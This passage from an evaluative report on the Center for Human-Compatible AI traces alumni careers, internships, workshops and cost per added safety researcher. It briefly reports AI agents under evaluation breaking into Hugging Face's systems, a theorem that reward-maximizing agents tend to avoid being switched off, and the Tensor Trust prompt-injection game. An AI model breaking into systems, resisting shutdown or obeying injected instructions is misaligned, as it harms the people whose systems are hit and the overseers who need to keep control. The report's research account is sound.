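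People have also moved between Hadfield-Menell's group and the center. Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 review of problems with RLHF at MIT, had earlier written a paper with Filan, Critch and Russell. Julian Yocum, whom Hadfield-Menell supervised at MIT, began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024. Schools of thought normally spread through universities this way, but slowly, and Hadfield-Menell has had his own students only since 2021.

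### Lawrence Chan and the testing of models

Chan studied computer science and business at the University of Pennsylvania, where he worked on improving forecasts with machine learning. At Berkeley, under Dragan and Russell, he was first author of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), which is about a version of the assistance problem in which the human doesn't know what she likes and has to find out by trying things. Some of her early choices are experiments, so a robot that takes them all as evidence of settled tastes will misjudge what she likes.

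He then stopped working on assistance games. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, he worked on adversarial training and on interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers. He helped develop a way to test such explanations, called causal scrubbing. For example, to test the claim that a network answers a question using only the last word of a sentence, a researcher replaces the network's internal record of the other words with records from unrelated sentences. If the network's performance drops sharply, the claim is wrong, or at least incomplete.

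In January 2023 Chan joined METR, then called ARC Evals. He later left and rejoined in August 2024, as he explains in *Lawrence Chan*. In March 2025 he was the last-named author, usually a senior role, of the paper that introduced METR's time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and measured how often each model completed them. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail at those that take days. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time, according to a curve fitted to the results. This became one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress.

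Chan has also been a part-time manager of a fund that pays for work on long-term risks, and a board member of FAR AI. His profile on the forum LessWrong, *LawrenceC*, lists his current employer as Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Under a 2025 state law, developers of the most capable AI models have to report serious safety incidents to that office. He doesn't say what he does there. The profile is the only evidence for the move, but it is recent and includes a post about a security incident in July 2026.

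Two of the center's professors supervised Chan, which gives it a strong formal claim to have trained him. But his influential work came after he left, and used skills he seems to have learned at Redwood and METR. He may not have finished his doctorate. METR says only that he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the only degrees it lists are from Pennsylvania.

Filan also went to METR, where he now works on risk assessment. Before his doctorate he worked with Marcus Hutter and others on whether an AI would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to reach. They found that it wouldn't if it foresaw the effects of the change and judged the future by its present goals. At Berkeley he studied how to make neural networks easier to understand, and in December 2020 he started a podcast of long technical interviews about AI risk, with Critch, Shah and Gleave as his first three guests.

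### Sam Toyer and OpenAI

Toyer began under Russell in 2018, after working on computer vision and automated planning as an undergraduate in Australia. His first major paper from the center, *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), tested programs that learn by copying demonstrations. He, Shah, Russell and others built simple tasks, such as moving colored blocks into place, and then changed the colors, shapes or layout after training. The programs had mostly learned the details of the demonstrations rather than the task. A program that had seen a red block moved to the left might look for something red, or just go left. Standard fixes helped when only the appearance changed, but not when the task required different movements.

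He later moved to language models and their security. In 2023 Toyer, Watkins and others released *Tensor Trust*, an online game in which each player protects an imaginary bank account by writing instructions for a language model. Other players try to write a message that makes the model open the account anyway. Such attacks are called prompt injection, and they are a risk for any AI agent that reads emails or web pages written by strangers. Players wrote more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defenses, which gave researchers a large set of human-written examples. The work is closer to Gleave's attack on KataGo than to reward learning, because it looks for inputs that make a capable system fail.

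Toyer finished in 2024 and joined OpenAI, where CHAI lists him on the model safety team. He co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment*, a December 2024 paper on a method that trains models to recall OpenAI's written safety rules and reason about them before answering. OpenAI used the method for its reasoning models, which is a more direct effect on deployed systems than any of the center's papers is known to have had, though Toyer was one of fifteen authors and there is no public sign that he led the project.

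The method also fits oddly with what he learned from Russell. The company writes the rules and the model learns to apply them, whereas the kind of machine Russell proposes would treat any written rule as incomplete evidence of what people want.

### Postdocs

Turner, the best known of the center's postdocs, did his most cited work before he became one. He earned his doctorate at Oregon State University and had been an intern at the center. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which he wrote with Shah, Critch and two others, formalized an old worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep its options open.

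In a small example, an agent can go left to a single outcome or right to a choice of three. Its reward function is unknown, so each of the four outcomes is assumed equally likely to be its favorite, and a perfect agent would go right three times out of four. If going left means being switched off, most reward functions favor avoiding it. This is a broader version of Russell's remark about fetching the coffee. The theorem concerns agents that maximize their reward perfectly, with reward functions drawn evenly from a wide range, and doesn't establish what a company's training process will produce.

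As a research fellow at the center in 2022 and 2023, Turner studied how particular rewards and training methods shape what an AI system ends up valuing. He then joined Google DeepMind. The center supported him for about a year and helped with the power-seeking paper through Shah and Critch.

Two other postdocs became professors. Mohan spent four years with Russell and went to Oregon State in 2021. Erdem Biyik was Sadigh's doctoral student at Stanford. Russell and Dragan then mentored him in 2022 and 2023, and he is now at the University of Southern California. He studies how robots can choose the most informative questions to ask people, which Sadigh and Dragan had worked on together at Berkeley.

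### Professors who took industry jobs

Faculty have moved toward industry too. After OpenAI, Abbeel co-founded Covariant, which made software for warehouse robots. Amazon hired him in August 2024 and put him in charge of its research on frontier models at the end of 2025. In early 2024 Google DeepMind chose Dragan to lead a new organization for AI safety and alignment. Of these jobs, CHAI mentions only Abbeel's at OpenAI, and it still describes both as Berkeley professors.

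Griffiths had already moved to Princeton. Of the four Berkeley professors who launched the center, Russell seems to be the only one whose main work is still there. Dragan kept publishing papers with Berkeley students, including the AssistanceZero and reward-hacking papers, so her students didn't lose her all at once. The professors who have joined CHAI more recently, such as Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, work mainly on health, inequality and social data. Their work overlaps with the center's interest in how AI affects people, but it doesn't replace research on building robots that infer human goals.

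Critch, the center's research scientist, also spends most of his time elsewhere, as head of a company called Encultured AI.

### The argument about joining the labs

Six of the graduates, along with Turner and Dragan, went to Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether this is good.

The first argument for joining an AI company is access. A few companies have the most capable models, and outsiders usually see them only when they are finished. An employee can study a model during training, propose changes to it and argue against its release. Some problems also appear only in the largest systems. And a company that is going to build such systems anyway will presumably build them more safely if some of its researchers have spent years thinking about what could go wrong.

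Shah defended this kind of work in December 2025, telling Robert Wiblin, podcast host for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that he expects serious problems to become visible before they are catastrophic. He said researchers can already work on supervising systems that outperform people and on reading their internals, and can learn from what fails. According to a transcript, *rohin shah on agi safety*, his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He rejected the idea that the goal is to know how to align a superintelligence "or else do nothing."

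Russell, who had signed the statement on superintelligence two months earlier, holds a view close to the one Shah rejected. They differ over whether the first serious failure will leave time for a second attempt. Shah concedes some risk at the point where AI systems first become able to take over, because they may behave differently then than they did before. Wiblin pressed him on this, and on whether the good behavior of today's models is good evidence of how superhuman ones will behave. If it isn't, working on current problems is less valuable than it seems from inside a lab.

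One of the critics' two main charges is that safety researchers end up doing the companies' ordinary work, because a model that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. The standard example is RLHF, which Christiano and his co-authors developed partly for safety reasons and which made ChatGPT possible as a product. Christiano replied in a 2023 essay that companies would soon have developed RLHF themselves or got by with simpler methods, so his team's work had sped up progress only a little. That may be true, but the same reasoning would also reduce the benefits he could claim for the work.

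The second charge is that a well-staffed safety team makes a company look responsible, which reassures regulators and helps recruit other worried researchers, whether or not anyone listens to the team. 80,000 Hours, introducing an earlier interview with Shah, described his workplace as strange because its chief executive had said the research might cause human extinction and he had colleagues who thought the fear was overblown. Jan Leike, another inventor of RLHF, led a safety team at OpenAI until May 2024, when he resigned and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, so he evidently still believed in working at an AI lab.

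How much good a researcher does by joining a lab depends largely on who would otherwise have taken the job. Suppose she would do 10 units of useful safety work a year there, and the next applicant would do 8. By joining, she adds 2. If a small nonprofit would otherwise leave its post empty, she would add 5 there even if she were only half as productive. The same reasoning applies to the harm. If the lab would have hired someone equally impressive, her joining adds little to its credibility or speed. So a researcher who excuses the harm by saying that somebody else would have done it can't take full credit for the good, unless people who care about safety are much harder to replace than other staff. That may have been true in 2020, when Shah joined DeepMind. There are far more trained applicants now, so the argument for joining is probably weaker.

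The center's alumni provide a little evidence for each side. No lab is known to have adopted assistance games, even with Shah and Dragan in senior safety posts at one, which supports the critics. But Shah's team wrote a plan that takes the possibility of a misaligned model seriously, and Toyer helped change how OpenAI trains its models.

The incident Chan posted about in July 2026 shows how hard these cases are to judge. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics can point out that years of safety hiring didn't prevent the break-in, while defenders can answer that OpenAI's own staff traced it and published what they found. Nobody outside the company knows what Toyer or Watkins did about it, or whether anyone asked them to do anything.

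Researchers at an independent evaluator such as METR avoid part of the dilemma because the labs don't employ them. But METR needs the labs' cooperation to test unreleased models, and a company can cite outside testing as a sign of responsibility, just as it cites its own safety team.

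## Interns, workshops and the Alignment Newsletter

CHAI has had far more interns than doctoral students. It lists 60 former interns and 13 current ones, with one person on both lists, and mentions at least five other interns elsewhere. That makes at least 77 people, or about eight a year since the program began in 2017.

### How the internship works

The center started the program jointly with MIRI, which supplied three of the first six advisers. Applicants had to pick an open problem and propose an approach to it. The advisers warned that they wouldn't teach the material.

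Later internship calls had lower requirements. Applicants needed a background in mathematics and computer science, but not machine learning research experience (CHAI 2020). Undergraduates, graduate students and professional engineers could apply. Interns worked on a project with a mentor and joined the center's weekly seminars and annual workshop.

*CHAI internship applications are open* (2023) describes an internship of 12 to 16 weeks that paid $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 a month for remote work. Applicants sent a cover letter or a research proposal, and those who passed the first review took an online programming test. Mentors then interviewed the candidates who interested them, and candidates with several offers chose among the mentors. Erik Jenner, a doctoral student and former intern, posted the call, as his forum profile, *Erik Jenner*, shows. He told applicants that the center's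 interests were wider than its website suggested, and gave interpretability and attacks on language models as examples.

*CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a notice on an effective altruism jobs board, offered the same pay rates for the 2026 round.

Open Philanthropy paid for interns through BERI with a grant of $500,000 over two years. An internship costs about $14,000 to $18,500 at the Berkeley rate, so $250,000 a year would cover 13 to 18 interns if all of it went on stipends. Some of the money had to pay for software and computing, so the grant could support a program only slightly larger than the average of eight interns a year.

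The range of subjects has grown. CHAI (2024) advertised a separate policy internship for students to work out how to turn policy goals into technical requirements and technical concerns into policy. CHAI recently listed ten researchers as mentors. One of them, Mark Bedaywi, works on machines that start out uncertain of a user's preferences, which is the center's founding idea. Others work on healthcare data, interpretability, or how news feeds affect conflict, so an intern today could easily finish the program without working on an assistance game.

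### What the interns worked on

People who interned at the center co-wrote several of its papers. The 2019 paper on inferring preferences from the state of a room had five authors, including Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Jordan Alexander. Sören Mindermann was first author on the paper in which a robot asks its designer to choose between reward functions. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* had ten authors, three of whom were interns at some point.

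Two later interns worked with Scott Emmons on cases where a human and a machine know different things. Leon Lang's project led to the theory of raters who see only part of what an AI did, and Andrew Garber's led to the version of the off-switch game in which the assistant knows things the human doesn't.

Through its internship, the center also contributed more to one paper than the affiliations show. Of the five researchers who worked out what can't be learned about a reward function from evidence, only Russell listed the center as his affiliation. But Matthew Farrugia-Roberts came as an intern in 2021 to study the theory of reward learning with Adam Gleave and Joar Skalse, another intern.

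In an ambitious early project, the intern Alex Turner tried to stop machines from causing damage that their designers had forgotten to forbid. His method lets a machine do its task but discourages it from changing its ability to do other tasks. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might also ask it to finish her jigsaw puzzle. If it swallows a piece, it can no longer do that, so the method penalizes it for running over the puzzle even though nobody wrote a rule about puzzles. Turner hoped that preserving a machine's ability to do many tasks would usually also preserve what people care about.

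These are the successes, and the center has published no list of unsuccessful projects. According to the 2026 notice, most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. The jobs board discloses that an AI program wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible. Workshops at machine learning conferences usually review papers more lightly than the main conference does, and publish work in progress.

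### Where they went

The center's page is a poor guide to where interns are now, because most entries still describe the summer they arrived. The table lists ten former interns whose later careers can be traced because they have a profile at an employer or training program, founded something well known, or stayed close enough for CHAI to update their entry. This method favors interns who became known.

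| Former intern | Work as an intern | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Interpretability, with Daniel Filan | Head of mechanistic interpretability, Google DeepMind |
| Stephen Casper | Interpretability, with Filan | Assistant professor, Harvard Kennedy School |
| Erik Jenner | Making learned rewards easier to interpret, with Gleave | Safety researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Beth Barnes | Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms | METR, which she founded |
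| Alex Turner | Avoiding side effects | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Matthew Rahtz | Not recorded | Research engineer, Google DeepMind |
| Johannes Treutlein | Coordination between AI players, with Michael Dennis | Doctoral student, Berkeley |
| Julian Yocum | Negotiation between language models | Doctoral student, Berkeley |
| Michelle Li | Not recorded | Doctoral student, Berkeley |
| Steven Wang | Extending inverse reward design, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Unknown since a master's at ETH Zurich in 2023 |

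Outside sources confirm the best-known careers. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that uses models' internals to detect problems such as deception, and he has mentored about 60 MATS trainees. Harvard Kennedy School lists Casper on its faculty and says he writes for the International AI Safety Report. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site, lists the center among his former workplaces. The posts given for Turner, Rahtz and the three doctoral students come only from CHAI's page and may be out of date, since that page still describes Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI.

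CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019) provides a fairer sample, because it names nine interns from the first two years before most of them had become known. Barnes, Turner and Rahtz went on to work at AI labs. Wang stayed at the center as an engineer until 2021, Chris Cundy began a doctorate at Stanford, and Krasheninnikov came back for a third stint. CHAI's people page has no entry for the remaining three, who may still work in AI or may have left it. Three of these nine are therefore known to have worked at a lab, compared with five of the ten people in the table. The center may also have chosen not to name some interns.

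It is unclear how much the internship changed these careers. At least 13 of the 60 biographies of former interns mention effective altruism or a student group on AI safety, which the person had usually joined before arriving. Nanda had already spent time with safety researchers at Oxford and DeepMind. For people like him, the internship was probably one useful step among several. Rahtz described a bigger effect, writing that he came away with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable", though the center chose that comment for its own website.

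The clearest benefit to the center was recruitment. Jenner, Treutlein, Yocum and Li all returned to Berkeley as doctoral students. Jenner then helped supervise Lang, and in February 2025 he joined the Google DeepMind safety team that Rohin Shah leads. According to MATS's page *Erik Jenner*, he has mentored more than a dozen people at MATS, the center and other programs. The center now lists Yocum as a mentor too.

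### The annual workshop

The center's workshop grew quickly in its first four years. Russell counted 30 participants in 2017, 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online. According to his next report, more than 150 people from over 100 institutions attended online in 2021, for 26 talks and six dialogues. The 2026 workshop, planned for 250 guests, was the tenth, so the center has probably held one every year. *Stephen Casper* lists a talk on making AI models harder to tamper with that Casper gave at the 2025 workshop.

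Past participants recommend the people to invite, with some newcomers each year. This keeps the discussion at a high level, but attendance therefore depends on how many people the organizers wanted as well as how many wanted to come. The field also grew over the same years, and an online meeting is easy to attend.

Russell's 2020 report also states that a little over half of that year's participants reported making significant changes to their work as a result of the workshop. It doesn't give the number of respondents, the wording of the question or the definition of "significant." If all 150 participants answered, at least 76 reported such changes, but if only 60 answered, about 31 did, and the workshop may have changed the work of as few as a fifth of those who came. The share may also be inflated, because people who got a lot out of a workshop are more likely to fill in the form, and respondents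 were answering their hosts.

The timing is also a problem, because the workshop took place after the pandemic began and the report came out in September, so participants had at most about six months to change anything. Someone who planned a new project in June might have sincerely reported a change and then dropped the project by Christmas.

A figure like this can show that many participants found the workshop useful, and a very low one would have been a warning, but it can't show that half of them did different research afterward. To find that out, the center could have asked participants beforehand what they planned to work on and compared their answers with their papers a year or two later.

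The center was also active at larger conferences, where most of the audience had no prior interest in AI risk. Hadfield-Menell organized workshops on reliable machine learning at two major conferences in 2016 and 2017, and one on aligned AI in 2018. These workshops probably did more to advance Open Philanthropy's aim of making safety research mainstream than an invitation-only meeting could.

### The newsletter

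Shah started the Alignment Newsletter as a doctoral student. Each week it summarized new work on AI alignment, often with his opinion of it. By September 2020 it had over 1,700 subscribers, and a team of 12 had written summaries of almost 1,500 papers and put them in a public spreadsheet. The newsletter was also available in Mandarin.

In those years, alignment research was scattered across conference papers, preprints and blog posts, so newcomers had no obvious place to start. They could learn from the Alignment Newsletter's summaries which papers mattered and why an informed reader might disagree with them. The summaries covered the whole field, not only the center's work.

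The newsletter's 1,700 subscribers were a large audience for a technical newsletter in a field whose main Berkeley workshop drew 150 people, though the count doesn't measure how many read it or used it. Shah had the idea and did much of the work, and the center supported him while he did it. The newsletter appears to have stopped in 2022, after he had moved to DeepMind. CHAI's page still lists 600 subscribers, a figure from the newsletter's early days.

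### Courses and code

Russell's 2020 report lists three graduate courses. One is the 2016 course that first interested Jaime Fisac in the subject. Andrew Critch and Russell taught a course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in fall 2018. In spring 2020 Russell taught Foundations for Beneficial AI with two philosophers, Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday, and an economist, Shachar Kariv.

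The 2020 course covered how a machine should act for several people who want different things, a question the basic assistance game leaves out. If one housemate wants the rug clean before guests arrive and the other wants her puzzle left alone, a robot that knows both preferences perfectly still has to decide whose counts for more. Philosophers and economists have studied such choices for much longer than computer scientists have.

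Russell says the courses got Smitha Milli and others interested in the center's work and helped the student instructors understand the field better. He gives no enrollment figures. He also reports that more applicants to Berkeley's AI lab were mentioning the center, and that a record six doctoral students joined it in fall 2020. The trend in applications is hard to judge without numbers, but a named center probably makes a subject easier for applicants to find.

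The center's main software tool for other researchers is a code library called "imitation". FAR AI's page *Erik Jenner* describes it as seven algorithms written for PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks. Three imitate a demonstrator, three infer a reward function from demonstrations, and one learns a reward from comparisons, as in the first stage of RLHF.

Shared code makes experiments easier to trust. A researcher has to compare a new method with older ones, and if she writes her own versions of the older methods, she may put less effort into them. Her method can then score higher because of a bug in her version of an older one. With a common library, everyone compares against the same versions. The center also built tests for such algorithms, including a set of small diagnostic tasks that Pedro Freire, an intern, published in 2020 with Gleave, Sam Toyer and Russell.

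FAR AI lists the 2022 paper describing "imitation" among its own publications, so the center shares the credit. Nobody seems to have published a count of the library's current users. They are most likely researchers who study agents in simulated environments, since companies that train chatbots on human comparisons need software built for much larger models.

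## How much would have happened without the center

CHAI shares the credit for almost every paper, career and piece of software associated with it. Estimating the center's share of a result means asking what the same people would probably have done without it, who else was close to the same result, and what its money paid for that nobody else would have. The answers can differ within a single case. For example, Russell and Hadfield-Menell would almost certainly have kept working together in 2017, but without the grant Russell might have had no stipend to offer a student arriving from another field.

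"Without the center" can also mean two things. Open Philanthropy might have spent its $17.7 million outside Berkeley. Or it might have given the same professors ordinary research grants, as it did for Dragan's lab and Steinhardt's, and nobody would have opened a center. In the second case, the center deserves credit only for what a shared name, seminar and staff add to several well-funded labs. The estimates below assume the first case, which gives CHAI more credit.

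### What Russell had before the grant

Open Philanthropy counted about $2.1 million in other support for Russell in 2016: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. But the Leverhulme money came in over ten years, at $150,000 a year, while Open Philanthropy's launch grant was worth $1.1 million a year. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year in stipend, fees and overheads, which is a rough guess, the Leverhulme money could have paid for one or two students and the launch grant for eleven. Russell had also committed most of his existing money, or soon would.

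Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for an Expedition grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That would have been $700,000 to $1 million a year, nearly the launch grant's yearly amount. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because it was months away and the competition was strong. If Russell had a one in ten chance of winning, the expected funding was only $70,000 to $100,000 a year.

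Russell also already had the central idea. The first paper on assistance games and the course he taught with Dragan in spring 2016 both came before the center's launch.

Other people were also starting to work on AI safety. According to the wiki page *Timeline of AI safety*, OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence were founded in 2015. The page dates two other events to 2016, the release of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that set out practical safety problems for machine learning researchers, and Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety a focus area. Open Philanthropy was therefore looking for people to support, and would probably have found others if Russell had said no.

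### What the money changed

Open Philanthropy understood that Russell wouldn't announce a center without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Russell had an incentive to say he needed the funding because he was seeking a grant, but his finances make the claim believable. Without the center, he would probably have continued his research with a smaller group that had no name of its own.

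The center's name seems to have helped with recruitment. Russell reported that more applicants were mentioning CHAI, but he also wrote that several of the center's professors sat on the admissions committee, so his observation isn't independent. Some of those applicants would have come anyway. For example, if 20 people named the center in a given year and 12 of them would otherwise have named Russell or Dragan, the center attracted eight.

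Shah's move from programming languages is the best single piece of evidence that the center had a large effect, even though he was already convinced that the problem mattered. The center gave him supervisors who would take a fourth-year student with no record in the subject, which few universities could have done in 2017. According to CHAI, Michael Dennis made a similar move from theoretical computer science, but his entry doesn't explain why.

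Russell also reported that the center's graduate students valued its informal side more than its courses and seminars. They mentioned advice from other students, productive disagreement and a shared sense of purpose. This is the best argument for having a center, since separate grants to three professors wouldn't easily have produced these benefits. The argument is hard to check because it relies on the director's account of the students' views.

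The money's effect on Russell's own work is easier to see. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative employs his executive assistant, one of the center's three staff members, to handle travel, events and press and to support his research and advocacy. Russell would have given talks without an assistant, but probably not hundreds in a year.

### The funder's forecast

Open Philanthropy recorded one prediction with the 2016 grant, a 50% chance that two years later both the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider the center's reputation in the field reasonably good.

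The spending half of the prediction probably failed narrowly. The center spent about $1.45 million in 2018, and the total would have been only about $1.85 million even if all $404,000 of the 2017 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had gone to the center that year. Spending reached $2 million in 2019, a year late. The reputation half almost certainly came true, given that Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with more than twice the money. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published its own verdict.

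The forecast is a poor measure of impact, because a center could have met both conditions by hiring well-known professors to continue what they were already doing. One outcome also cannot show whether 50% was the right number.

In 2016 Russell thought the center could eventually use about $7 million a year. It spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic disrupted its plans. By late 2021 it had around $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for about six years at the $1.75 million it planned to spend the next year. Open Philanthropy's renewal raised the center's direct support from $1.1 million to $2.4 million a year and was intended to let it expand its research and student training. The center was about the same size in 2026 as in 2020.

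The first grant probably made much more difference than the second. Money was the main obstacle in 2016. By 2021 the center was probably shorter of professors with time to supervise than of money, and its professors were taking jobs in industry. Rising salaries and computing costs may explain part of the gap between the two grants.

### The cases compared

The table applies the same questions to the center's main results. The last column is a judgment of how much of each result would be missing if the center had never opened.

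| Result | What the same people would probably have done | Who else was close | Center's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper on assistance games | Published it, since it came out before the launch | Alan Fern's group, in 2014 | Almost none |
| Off-switch game and obedience paper | Written most of it, perhaps later | MIRI, on the problem but not this solution | Small |
| Reward learning | Continued in Dragan's lab with other grants | OpenAI and DeepMind | Small to moderate |
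| *Human Compatible* | Russell would have written a similar book | Nick Bostrom, in 2014 | Small |
| Attacks on KataGo | Uncertain, since Gleave might not have come to Berkeley | Finbarr Timbers and colleagues | Moderate |
| AssistanceZero | Probably nothing on this scale | Nobody known | Large |
| Internships | Supervised a few visitors informally | MIRI at first, MATS later | Large at first, smaller now |

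Reward learning had the most competition. In *What's Been Happening in AI Alignment*, a talk from the field's early years, Shah named OpenAI, DeepMind and the research organization Ought alongside CHAI as groups working on the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what people want. The companies had more engineers and computers, and they produced the version of reward learning that changed the industry. Without the center, chatbots would probably work much as they do now, but some theory would be missing or late, such as the analysis of raters who see only part of what an AI did.

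The KataGo result depended more on Gleave than on money. He needed little computing at first, but he needed the freedom to pursue an odd idea, which he had as a doctoral student in Russell's group. Without him, Timbers and colleagues would probably still have shown around 2022 that a strong Go program could lose to a weak opponent. It might have taken longer to discover that an amateur could win the same way by hand, and the experiments on defenses might not have happened.

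By contrast, the center can claim most of the credit for AssistanceZero. The center's grant paid for part of the work, and no other group was trying to solve assistance games with so many possible goals. No company is known to use the method.

The center's share tends to be largest for results that few other people were pursuing, often because few thought them useful. Suppose a widely adopted result is worth 100 units and the center supplied 2% of it, while a neglected result is worth 5 units and the center supplied 60%. The center contributed 2 units in the first case and 3 in the second. A small share of an important result can therefore be worth about as much as a large share of an obscure one, though neither the shares nor the values are easy to estimate. The neglected result could also become much more valuable if assistance games turn out to be the right way to build advanced systems.

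### Other ways into the field

How much difference the center made to someone's career depends heavily on when they started. In 2017 someone who wanted to do a doctorate on AI safety had few obvious places to go. Today a student at Berkeley can instead join the group of Jacob Steinhardt, who entered the field without the center's help. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a doctoral student at Stanford and joined the Berkeley faculty later. He probably co-supervised Dan Hendrycks, who has had more influence than most of the center's own students.

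Steinhardt is a CHAI affiliate, so the two groups aren't fully separate, but the funder has paid for his research directly. Its computing grant to his lab was $2.6 million over three years, or about $860,000 a year, which is over three quarters of what the launch grant provided each year for the whole center. A funder can evidently support safety research at Berkeley one lab at a time, but it is less clear that students in separate labs would get the mutual support that CHAI's students say they value.

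MATS, which started in 2021, pairs trainees with a working researcher for a few months, while a doctorate takes five or six years. MATS can also train far more people. Neel Nanda alone has mentored about 60 there, while the center has had at least 77 interns in its whole history. But a doctorate does some things a short program can't, such as qualifying people to become professors who train their own students. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT is the clearest example.

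The center's internship probably made more difference in 2018 than it does now. Someone turned down in 2018 might have gone back to an ordinary software job, whereas someone turned down in 2026 can apply to MATS and several similar programs. But CHAI helped to staff those programs. Nanda was an intern at the center, and Daniel Filan worked for MATS after his doctorate. Other organizations' records therefore include some of the center's effect on careers.

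CHAI's students also helped people who never joined the center. According to Russell's 2020 report, Gleave volunteered with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, students and staff advised people interested in safety at effective altruism conferences, and Hadfield-Menell guided graduate students at other universities remotely. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those people went into the field.

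The biographies of the center's own people give a rough idea of how they came to the center. Steven Wang, who became a research engineer there, got interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours' career guide. Filan had worked on the subject before his doctorate, and Fisac had taken the 2016 course. The center chose these few cases, so they can't replace a proper survey, but several of these people were interested in safety before the center could have influenced them.

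A commenter in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a forum discussion of a yearly survey of safety research for donors, distinguished two ways to increase the number of safety researchers, which are to train people who already care about the problem and to persuade skilled AI researchers to work on it. The commenter expected the first group to take longer to become good researchers, but to be easier to bring back if they lost sight of the real problem.

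The center seems to have done more to help people who already wanted to enter the field than to persuade established researchers to join it. Many of the people it helped would have found another way in. Persuading an established researcher probably changes more per person, since she would otherwise have kept doing something else. Open Philanthropy had hoped for some of both. Dragan, who went on to lead safety work at Google DeepMind, would be the most valuable example of persuasion, but she was teaching and writing about the subject with Russell before the center opened.

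### What outside assessments add

Founders Pledge wrote that the center had already had "significant success" in research, in building the field and in public leadership. But it reported only "some evidence" that the center had helped the field grow, and it relied on Daniel Dewey, the funder's own program officer, for that evidence.

According to the EA Forum, the center was one of four organizations Founders Pledge recommended in its report on safeguarding the long-term future. Donors use such recommendations to decide where to give next, not to judge what past funding achieved. A center can have done excellent work and still have little use for another donation, as was probably true of CHAI in late 2021.

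Riedel and Deibel, who counted citations to safety research from 2016 to 2020, ranked the center second among organizations for technical work and MIRI third. Their ranking is better evidence that other researchers noticed the work. But it includes papers that the center's professors would have written anyway, and large academic groups publish more than small nonprofits do. CHAI's papers also appeared at mainstream conferences more often than most safety organizations' papers did, partly because some of them had little to do with extreme risks.

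None of these assessments compares the center with a world in which it didn't exist.

### An estimate from the alumni

The careers of the 18 graduates whose supervisors and jobs are listed above allow a rough calculation of the center's effect. Each graduate gets an estimated chance of doing work about as useful for AI safety if the center had never opened. A graduate with a 70% chance counts as 0.3 of an added career. The chance is close to 100% for graduates whose present work has little to do with safety, because their work has little safety value to credit to the center.

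These chances are guesses based on when people started, who supervised them and what they had done before. The strict reading assumes that motivated people nearly always get into the field somehow, while the generous one assumes that the center was often decisive.

| Graduates | Main reason for the chances | Strict | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Already convinced, but changed fields | 90% | 60% | 30% |
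| Toyer, Emmons | Russell's students, no known earlier safety work | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Dennis, Gleave, Chan, Milli | Center's professors and subjects, some earlier interest likely | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Filan, Gates | Earlier safety work (Filan), supervisor in cognitive science (Gates) | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Hadfield-Menell | Started on assistance games before the launch | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Fisac | Interest came from the 2016 course | 100% | 90% | 70% |
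| Gilbert, Watkins, Bajcsy, Rashidinejad | Work only partly about safety, or other supervisors | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Hendrycks, Sadigh | Trained mostly elsewhere | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Kurutach | Little connection to safety | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Added careers** | | **1.2** | **3.5** | **6.3** |
| **Direct grants per added career** | | **$14.8 million** | **$5.1 million** | **$2.8 million** |

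In the middle reading, the center added 0.4 of a career through Shah, 0.8 through Toyer and Emmons together, 1.2 through the next four and 1.1 through the other eleven. Dividing $17.7 million by the total of 3.5 gives $5.1 million per added career. If an added career means 20 years of useful work, that is about $250,000 a year, roughly what it might cost to employ a senior researcher. The strict reading gives about $740,000 a year and the generous one about $140,000.

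These costs are too high in one respect, because the grants also paid for research, interns, workshops and staff. Most of the 18 enrolled before the 2021 renewal, which has also supported students who aren't in the table. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the middle reading the same.

| Change to the middle reading | Cost per added career |
|---|---|
| None | $5.1 million |
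| Use the strict chances | $14.8 million |
| Use the generous chances | $2.8 million |
| Count only the 2016 and 2019 grants | $1.6 million |
| Charge half of the grants to doctoral training | $2.5 million |
| Add the grants made through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $5.9 million |
| Add 60 former interns at 0.05 of a career each | $2.7 million |
| Add 60 former interns at 0.1 of a career each | $1.9 million |

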